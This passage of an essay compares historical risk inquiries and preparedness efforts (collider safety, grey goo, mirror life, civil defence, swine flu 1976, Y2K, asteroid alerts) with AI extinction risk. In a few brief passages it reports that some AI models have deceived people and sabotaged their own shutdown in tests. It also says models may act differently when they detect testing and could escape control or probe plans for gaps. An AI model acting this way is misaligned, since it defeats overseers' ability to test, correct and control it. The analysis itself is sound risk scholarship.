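Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The reasoning looks excellent, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If it does contain one, the reader puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. Multiplying these two probabilities gives one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake, so making their original calculation more precise would hardly help.

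One mistake in a thousand is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know lives are at stake. The strangelet estimate took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the estimate would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the reported risk.

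Experts can get a theory or model wrong as well as the arithmetic. In 1954 scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had correctly ruled out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. They were some of the most capable physicists alive and knew the work was dangerous, but they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

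Someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC could accept at most about a one in 6.5 million chance that it would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments like the LHC's were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15% to stay within that limit. Ord and his colleagues saw no good grounds for such confidence and said that the safety report of the time shouldn't be the final word. CERN went ahead without the further analysis they wanted.

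The formula helps a reader see where the risk could lie but not how large it is, because the result depends on the probability of disaster if the argument fails, and nobody knows how to estimate that. A hole in a proof that something is safe doesn't make the thing dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the cosmic-ray argument, the estimated risk went down. If the reader in the example had put the chance of disaster at one in a million if the argument was wrong, the total would have been about two in a billion, close to what the report claimed.

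Ord and his colleagues answer two other objections well. The first is that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a falling pencil won't end the world. They reply that nobody can prove that *not* dropping it is safe either, and that the two fears cancel out because there is no mechanism for either. The second is that their own paper might be mistaken. They agree, and calculate that even someone who thinks the paper is 90% likely to be wrong should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

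The argument has a narrower use for AI. No safety calculation for superintelligence has put the risk at one in a billion, and most researchers' estimates are so high that a small chance of error barely affects them. But the argument does apply to a confident sceptic who claims that the risk of extinction is one in a million. If the sceptic's reasoning has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 2%, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. The same method also lowers very high estimates. If the case for Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 10%, the figure falls to about 95%. Most people would want to allow much more than 5% for error in either case.

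### Grey goo

The fear of runaway nanotechnology faded without a decisive calculation. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough raw material. People called the result "grey goo".

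In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience with an article in *Wired* magazine. He argued that self-replicating machines, engineered organisms and intelligent robots were too dangerous to develop, and that scientists should give up some kinds of research. That year Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated what would happen if self-replicating machines consumed the biosphere. A fast outbreak would give off enough heat for people to notice, while one slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months. The calculation gave defenders something to look for, but Freitas assumed that the machines could exist.

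Richard Smalley, a chemist with a Nobel Prize, denied this, arguing that no mechanical fingers could be small enough to place single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. He and Drexler argued in print until 2003 without agreeing. By then the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. In July 2004 the two academies reported that they saw no sign that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and they told regulators to look instead at tiny manufactured particles that people might breathe in. A month earlier Drexler had withdrawn much of the fear himself. He and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular-scale factories would not need machines that copied themselves freely, so grey goo could hardly happen by accident and would be difficult to build on purpose. Drexler also said he wished he had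 never used the phrase "grey goo".

The inquiry did little harm, apart from some damage to the reputation of Drexler, whose wider ideas many scientists now associated with science fiction. It also gave regulators a real problem to work on. But it is weak evidence that experts can handle a looming catastrophe, because no one was close to building an assembler and so no one had to stop doing anything. Grey goo is the best precedent for someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, but the comparison became harder to make once AI companies had products that could write software and break into computers.

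### Mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror life had been trying to create it, or helping others who were. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

In February 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects to America's National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. The biologist John Glass recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool, and that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were in the room. The same year, as Ornes reports, the charity Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including this one. Esvelt grew worried, and in February 2022 he explained his reasoning to the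 Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping he had missed something. Relman hoped so too, and consulted other specialists. A growing group then spent months inviting experts to refute the claim that mirror bacteria could threaten humanity, and nobody did so to the group's satisfaction.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, most of whom had begun as sceptics, published their conclusions in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a technical report of 299 pages. They explain that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium, made of mirror-image molecules, might therefore multiply unhindered in people, animals and plants if it entered through a cut or the lining of the gut. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. It would find less food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness,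 but *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and so could its mirror image.

The scientists didn't think better laboratories would solve the problem. Engineers could make the first mirror bacterium depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, but once it existed, someone else could fairly easily remove that safeguard. Glass told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that none of them had thought of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, but that work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, should continue.

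Other scientists are not convinced. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms in Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete and survive poorly. He later put the danger at about "position 382" on his list of threats to the human race. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium would delay useful medicine. Some critics add that certain sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms on disease-causing microbes, and the immune system copes with both.

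Laboratory experiments can settle part of this dispute. They already show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells need, and that they don't reliably trigger antibody production. But the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that nobody can confirm how mirror bacteria would spread without making them. The case for stopping is therefore that the harm might be boundless, while the benefits of a whole mirror organism are small because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways.

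### What the warning about mirror life achieved

The group told governments before it told the public. Relman briefed the White House and the National Security Agency, and others spoke to the United Nations, Britain and Singapore. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass explained the danger to fellow specialists at a closed meeting a few weeks before publication, and they had to keep it to themselves. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who was listening, expected an outcry when the news came out and was shocked when there was hardly any. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues still found little awareness of the subject outside specialist circles, as they reported in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*.

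Without public alarm, the scientists got much of what they wanted. A team writing for Think Global Health knew of no researcher who still aimed to create mirror life. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of science, said it wouldn't fund such work, and a UNESCO committee on bioethics called for a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described the risks as "extraordinarily high" and asked governments to agree on red lines. On 20 July, 19 months after the warning, the United States Government (2026) used a footnote in a policy on dangerous biological research to bar federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

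The ban has large gaps. It covers research funded by the US government, which concedes that stopping privately funded research will take further action. It also exempts most purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents. No treaty binds other countries. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would be futile and that a lasting agreement must include China.

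Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Kate Adamala, the first author of the 2024 warning, would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because the steps after that would be fairly easy. Zhu wants mirror ribosomes because they could manufacture drugs. Meanwhile, the necessary skills are improving. In 2026 Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could grow and divide for a few generations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will help with the remaining obstacles, though current models have little data on mirror molecules.

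It is too early to call this a success. Most experts think a mirror bacterium is ten to thirty years away, so the agreement has not yet been tested by anyone who is close to making one and wants to finish.

### Why these inquiries worked, and how AI compares

In the cases that went well, experts could check the mechanism they feared, few people could have caused the disaster, and those people could stop. The table shows how far each condition held and what people would have given up by stopping.

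| Case | What experts could check beforehand | Who would have had to stop | What they would have given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Energy gains and losses in hot air | One secret project | The atomic bomb, in wartime |
| Recombinant DNA | The effect of altered bacteria on animals | Many laboratories, most with public funding | Months of research |
| Colliders | Stars and moons that cosmic rays had already struck | Two laboratories | A very expensive machine |
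| Grey goo | Little, without a working design | Nobody yet | Almost nothing |
| Mirror life | Reactions to separate mirror molecules | A few research groups | A long-term ambition with few practical uses |

Scientists stopped when they had little to lose by stopping. In the two cases where they would have lost a great deal, they concluded that there was no danger and carried on. They appear to have been right, but the record contains no example of experts giving up something hugely valuable because of their own findings, so giving up AI for that reason would be unprecedented.

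AI partly meets the condition of a testable mechanism. Researchers can test whether a model deceives people or sabotages its own shutdown, and some models have done both. They can't yet test what a superintelligence would do, and they have no natural equivalent of cosmic rays, which had produced collisions like the physicists' for billions of years. A model's behaviour in a test may also be a poor guide if the model can tell that it is being tested, a problem the physicists studying nitrogen didn't have. Price is right that officials often have to work with rough and contested expert judgements because doing nothing is a choice too. But AI researchers lack the broad agreement found among the physicists who reviewed the colliders.

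Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, far fewer than the laboratories that used recombinant DNA in the 1970s. This helps less than it seems to, because the companies are in rival countries and anybody can download models not far behind the best. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants, and the American ban on mirror organisms works the same way. AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so governments have no grants to withdraw and would have to pass laws.

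AI does worst on the third condition, the power to stop. Berg could put off his own experiment, and Adamala could drop a line of research and still have a career. Jacob Coxon could only resign, and the work he objected to continued without him. The executives who could halt it must consider shareholders and competitors, and each can say, perhaps truthfully, that stopping alone would change little. An inquiry by the companies' own experts would also share the weakness of the collider reviews, and much more money would depend on the answer.

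The United Nations has set up something closer to an independent review. In February 2026 it confirmed 40 members of an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the panel that assesses climate research. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "less hype, less fear", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). When the panel reported, its co-chair Maria Ressa said that the risks "to our species" were too high on the present course, according to TradeArabia. The panel can advise governments on the evidence, but it has no power over what any laboratory builds.

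## When governments prepared for a disaster that might not come

A government can prepare for a catastrophe even when it can't stop the people who might cause it. Since 1945 governments have prepared for nuclear war, new strains of flu, asteroids and a fault in the world's computers, and most of these dangers never arrived. An unused plan is hard to judge because it may have been a waste, sensible insurance or, in what is called the preparedness paradox, the reason nothing happened. The best evidence comes from plans that proved useful for something else, and from comparing places that prepared with places that didn't.

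### Shelters and drills against nuclear war

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American officials expected the next war to bring nuclear attacks on their cities. The new Federal Civil Defense Administration taught schoolchildren to "duck and cover" and ran a yearly national drill called Operation Alert. New weapons soon made the plans outdated. Evacuating a city made some sense when bombers needed hours to arrive, but missiles cut the warning to about half an hour. Hydrogen bombs also spread radioactive dust, or fallout, far beyond the area they destroyed.

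Congress paid for only a fraction of what the planners wanted. In its first year the agency asked for $403 million and got about $32 million. In 1957 a committee advising President Eisenhower proposed spending about $25 billion on shelters, and he declined. President Kennedy obtained about $207 million during the Berlin crisis of 1961, mostly to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings. Switzerland, by contrast, has required builders to provide for shelters since the 1960s and now has more shelter places than residents.

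Shelters would have worked better in some attacks than in others. By a common rule of thumb, the radiation from fallout drops to a tenth each time the number of hours since the explosion grows sevenfold. After two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour, so people who stayed in a good basement might well have survived a small attack, or a war in a neighbouring country. A basement near the explosion would have been useless. After an all-out war, survivors would have come out to a country with few hospitals and failing harvests.

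The sociologist Guy Oakes argues in *The Imaginary War* (1994) that the real purpose of the American programme was to manage emotions. Officials wanted people to believe they could survive a nuclear war, because otherwise the public might not support a policy of threatening one. Pacifists in New York went to jail for sitting outside during the drills, and the protests grew until the government ended Operation Alert in the early 1960s. Twenty years later a Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, told a reporter that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. Remarks like that helped the nuclear freeze movement recruit members.

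There is little evidence that shelters made leaders more willing to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked what civil defence could do for people within range of the missiles and learned that it could do very little. Switzerland had the best shelters in the world but no nuclear weapons. But the critics were right that officials sometimes overstated people's chances of surviving the worst case.

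Some of the preparations proved useful in emergencies nobody had planned for. Soviet engineers built Kyiv's metro stations deep enough to serve as shelters, and in 2022 thousands of people slept in them while Russia fired conventional missiles at the city. When an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, a teacher named Yulia Karbysheva saw the flash and, not knowing what it was, ordered her 44 pupils under their desks as in a Cold War drill. The blast then broke the windows, and she was badly cut, but none of the children were.

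### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 a flu virus resembling one found in pigs infected about 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The illness was mild apart from one or two deaths, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. But scientists thought the virus descended from the 1918 pandemic virus, which caused about 546,000 excess deaths in the United States, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. People under 50 had no antibodies to the new virus.

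*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the following administration, reconstructs what happened next. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the entire population before winter. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress gave it $135 million. Nobody had estimated the probability of a pandemic numerically, because Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, thought it unprofessional.

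The experts who advised Sencer felt they could manage without one. *Reflections*, the last chapter of the inquiry, describes how a member of their committee named Stallones saw the choice:

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Vaccinate** | Public health protected | No harm to health |
| **Don't vaccinate** | Avoidable deaths | No harm to health |

The United States ended up vaccinating without a pandemic, and the vaccinations harmed people's health. The table leaves out that harm, so it implies that vaccinating can never be the worse choice for health, whatever the odds of a pandemic. People sometimes argue the same way about extinction, assuming that an unnecessary precaution costs only money.

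The programme was slow to start. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers, mainly because they feared the cost of defending millions of lawsuits, even baseless ones. Vaccinations began on 1 October, after Congress made the government liable for claims. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccinations. The deaths were a coincidence. CDC staff had expected some such deaths, since many old people die on any given day, but hadn't warned the public for fear of putting people off vaccination.

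In November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill. More cases followed, and on 16 December officials suspended the programme, which never resumed. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, though almost no swine flu had appeared since Fort Dix. The Immunization Safety Review Committee, an American expert panel, later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link between the vaccine and the syndrome in adults. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases. A trade magazine article, *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, gives the reported number of deaths as 25.

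Sencer never accepted that he had been wrong. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) wrote that when lives are at stake, "it is better to err on the side of overreaction". A rough calculation partly supports them. If a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 had come, and the vaccine had prevented half the deaths, vaccinating 40 million people would have saved about 100,000 lives. Even if the chance of such a pandemic was only 1%, the expected benefit was 1,000 lives saved, far more than the 25 deaths the shots may have caused. The shots were worth giving unless the chance had fallen below about 1 in 4,000.

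The stronger criticism is that Sencer combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Manufacture was urgent because the vaccine grew in fertilised eggs and farmers were about to slaughter the roosters, but vaccination was not urgent. One member of the advisory committee wanted to store the vaccine, which could not have harmed anyone while it was in storage. *Reflections* suggests starting vaccination automatically after a second outbreak of a stated size. Officials reasonably feared that flu would then spread faster than they could vaccinate. In 2009, when another swine flu did spread, most of the American vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. But manufacturers had to make that vaccine from scratch, while in 1976 the doses would already have been in storage. Sceptical states claimed they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months.

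The programme was also very hard to stop. In July, Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability still "unknown". This was true, but most specialists by then felt that the odds were dropping every week. Because Cooper gave no estimate that could fall, Ford had no reason to reconsider. *Reflections* recommends asking at the outset what evidence would make officials change course, and what they would do instead. A committee member named Alexander asked Sencer that question in 1976, but the committee did not answer it.

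Neustadt and Fineberg's inquiry is mildly reassuring for people who worry about the harm false alarms do. They found officials who were still embarrassed a year later, but they thought the effect on the general public was small, and possibly good for vaccination. They also admitted that nobody had solid information about the effect on the public.

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 might subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Forecasts ranged from wrong bills to failures in banking, power grids and air traffic control. This threat had an exact date, and engineers could test a computer for it by setting the clock forward.

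Slate puts worldwide spending on the Y2K problem at about $300 billion to $500 billion. The American government alone spent more than $8 billion, according to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000). When the date came, there were scattered failures but no general breakdown anywhere. American intelligence agencies lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, told more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

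Officials credited the preparations. USINFO (2000) quotes Bruce McConnell, who ran a coordinating centre set up under the United Nations, as saying that millions of people had "averted that crisis". This is the usual preparedness paradox, but in this case countries that had prepared less provided a comparison group. In September 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was especially worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. If preparation had saved the Americans, the countries that prepared less should have suffered much more, but they did not. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

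In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin judged most of the spending to have been unproductive or at least misdirected. The alternative was to repair critical systems in advance and fix the rest when they failed, as people do with other software faults. In *Y2K*, he also points to evidence that most people ignored. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 30% of the failures to occur before 2000, as computers began handling later dates. There were no serious incidents during 1999, even among the schools and firms that had done little, so that would have been a good time to cut back.

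Defenders of the spending have several answers. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that big companies in Italy and Spain had not ignored the problem, whatever their governments did, and that the countries that started first paid more and then helped the others. Smaller organisations had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand for a while. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to report failures.

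Embarrassed officials might hide a payroll failure, but they couldn't hide a national blackout, so Bennett's answer explains little. The point about help is stronger, because if Italians were using software that Americans had already repaired, American spending protected Italy too, and the comparison understates how useful that spending was. But this justifies repairing widely used software and important systems, not checking every school's computers. Nobody knows how much money went to each, because nobody investigated. According to Computerworld, the House subcommittee called the federal spending justified on the grounds that private companies had also spent heavily. But those companies may have been copying one another or worrying about lawsuits.

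Researchers could make a similar comparison for lesser AI disasters. If some hospitals prepare for an attack by AI agents and others don't, researchers can see how each group copes.

### Pandemic plans before COVID-19

Pandemics are not speculative in the way AI extinction is, since three flu pandemics had already occurred in the twentieth century before 1976. Even so, American planning before that year mostly began after a new virus had appeared. Interest rose again when bird flu spread in Asia, and in 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare.

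Pandemic plans had their first real test in the swine flu of 2009, which turned out to be mild for most people. Under the rules of the time, a virus counted as a pandemic based on how far it had spread, regardless of how many people it killed. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story blamed the overreaction on the World Health Organization's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". Even a plan with a clear trigger can lead to overreaction if the trigger ignores how severe the threat is.

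Officials also rehearsed for pandemics. In 2016 Britain held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic and showed that the country couldn't cope with one. In 2019 an American exercise, Crimson Contagion, simulated a flu from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge and ran short of medical supplies. COVID-19 exposed many of the same faults a few months later. The exercises had found real weaknesses, but governments had not fixed them. The United States had handed out about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile in 2009 and never properly replaced them.

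Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had planned for flu and concentrated on coping with deaths rather than stopping the virus from spreading. In October 2019 an international index had ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, but both later had high death rates for rich countries. However, a later study that adjusted for the age of populations and uncounted deaths found that better-prepared countries generally lost fewer people, though the United States remained an exception.

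South Korea did much better early on because it had learned from a recent failure. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 its experts rehearsed a scenario in which a family came home from China with an unexplained pneumonia. Regulators approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases.

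Earlier research also helped. Scientists who had worked on MERS vaccines already knew which part of a coronavirus to copy, which helped them design a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic code. So the most useful preparations were general abilities, such as testing people quickly and making new vaccines, while detailed plans for flu were much less help. AI planners could also prepare for the wrong disaster, and they have no earlier cases to draw on.

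### Finding and deflecting asteroids

Asteroid defence is the strongest example in favour of planning, and much of its success came from finding and tracking asteroids. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which could cause a global catastrophe. The search cost only a few million dollars a year at first. NASA reached the target about a decade later, and none of the large asteroids it knows of will hit the Earth in the next century. The search removed most of the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids. Smaller asteroids are still a problem. Fewer than half of those above 140 metres are known, and a new space telescope to look for them will launch in September 2027 at the earliest.

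NASA has also tested a defence. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft flew into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no threat to the Earth. The mission cost about $325 million. The crash shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about 33 minutes, far more than NASA's minimum goal of a 73-second change. Deflecting an asteroid heading for the Earth would still need years of warning.

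The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) describes two bodies, set up through the UN, that coordinate preparations for an asteroid impact. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks threats, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) considers what to send into space. Their first real alert came from 2024 YR4, an asteroid that a telescope in Chile spotted on 27 December 2024. IAWN issued its first official warning on 29 January 2025, when the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%.

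The odds then rose to 2.3% and, on 18 February, to 3.1%, the highest that NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next day they fell to 1.5%, then to 0.28% and 0.004%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). IAWN called off the alert on 24 February.

The estimated chance of an asteroid impact usually rises and then suddenly falls as measurements improve, so this pattern isn't a sign of error. Astronomers know the asteroid will be somewhere along a strip of space on the day it might hit. Suppose the strip is 100 Earth diameters long and the Earth lies inside it. The chance of a collision is then about 1%. Better measurements shrink the strip to a third of that length, and if the Earth is still inside, the chance is about 3%. After another improvement the Earth is probably outside, and the chance drops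 to almost nothing. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist, explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat* that the true probability is always zero or one, and any number in between "is just the space of your uncertainty".

Astronomers had to coordinate to get those measurements. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the asteroid faded as it moved away, until only the largest telescopes could see it. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week. IAWN helped astronomers share their schedules so that they could check one another's results without wasting scarce telescope time. In 2004, the asteroid Apophis briefly had a similar chance of hitting the Earth, but archived images from before its discovery ruled out that impact within days. The estimated chance that YR4 would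 hit the Moon stood at about 4% until the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. IAWN's *2024 YR4* gives that chance as zero.

### A scale that links odds to a response

Binzel also devised the Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999 to explain such threats to the public. It ranks an object from 0 to 10 by its chance of hitting the Earth and the energy it would release, and most levels state who ought to pay attention. This is a shortened version of the scale that NASA publishes:

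| Level | Threat | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No real chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter | None from the public |
| 2 | A fairly close pass, with a collision very unlikely | Attention from astronomers |
| 3–4 | At least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction | Attention from the public and officials too, if less than a decade away |
| 5–6 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional (5) or global (6) disaster | Governments may need contingency plans, if less than one decade (5) or three decades (6) away |
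| 7 | An unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe within a century | International contingency planning |
| 8–10 | A certain collision | None stated |

YR4 reached Level 3, but SMPAG has more exact rules of its own. Under its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, IAWN should warn the world about any object wider than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. Planning for a space mission also starts at 1%, for objects over 50 metres wide that could hit within 50 years. Preparing people on the ground starts at 10%, for objects over 20 metres wide that could hit within 20 years. SMPAG describes the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. For YR4, which was probably about 60 metres wide, the rules called for a warning and some thought about a mission, but not for evacuation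 plans.

Astronomers learned to word their impact warnings carefully. The first version of their risk scale described Levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". New observations kept ruling out possible impacts, and a NASA manager, Donald Yeomans, complained in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the public saw his agency predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. In 2005 the wording became "meriting attention by astronomers", as Rayl (2005) reported. The calculations behind the levels stayed the same. Even the description of Level 7 still doesn't specify what an international plan should contain.

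Nobody can yet calculate a Torino level for AI, because there is no agreed model to calculate from. Astronomers calculate the odds of an impact from the laws of motion and its energy from the object's size and speed, and three centres do this separately. If officials borrowed the asteroid network's 1% rule, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would fall below the threshold for a warning, while the AI experts' 3% would exceed it. The damage is also unclear, since the AI Impacts surveys don't separate extinction from other outcomes.

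The asteroid 2024 YR4 would also have followed the same path if nobody had seen it, while publishing a danger level for AI might change what companies and governments do, and so change the danger. Solving these problems would take a tested theory of how AI systems come to escape control, and measurements that different laboratories could repeat, rather than better surveys.

A scale like the Institute for Security and Technology's five warning levels can rank what AI systems have already done. This helps in deciding how to respond to an incident, but it doesn't measure the chance of a worse one, so officials shouldn't present it to the public as a forecast.

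### When preparation was worth it

Plans worked best when people could measure the threat and change the plan as the measurements changed. The asteroid 2024 YR4 frightened some people for a few weeks, until evidence that anyone could check ended the alert. The swine flu programme had no such way to end, and an AI programme could easily have the same problem. If a law declares an emergency for as long as catastrophe remains "possible", the emergency will continue however many years pass without incident. An AI plan should state what would lower the alert, such as a year in which independent testers try hard to get new models to escape and none does.

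Reversible steps also did less harm when the forecast was wrong. A government can throw away unused vaccine but can't undo an injection. For AI, it is easy to reverse a week-long pause of one company's agents or a reservation of computers for an emergency investigation, but not a power cut to a whole region. But reversible steps may be too weak or too slow, as Sencer feared a stockpile would be. Officials can reduce that problem by finishing the slow work early, as the Koreans did when they changed the law on tests years before they needed it.

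Benefits that don't depend on the disaster happening are the easiest to defend, though people tend to exaggerate them afterwards. Kyiv's deep stations and the MERS vaccine research were valuable. Spending on the year 2000 problem left many organisations with newer software, but that hardly justifies $300 billion, since they could have bought the software anyway.

None of these cases closely matches extinction by AI. A capable AI might look for gaps in a plan, which flu and asteroids can't do. Nuclear war comes closest, because the enemy could adapt and the worst outcome was the death of most people. Plans to survive it were also the least convincing. Shelters could have saved many people in a limited attack, but the only good protection against an all-out war was to prevent it.
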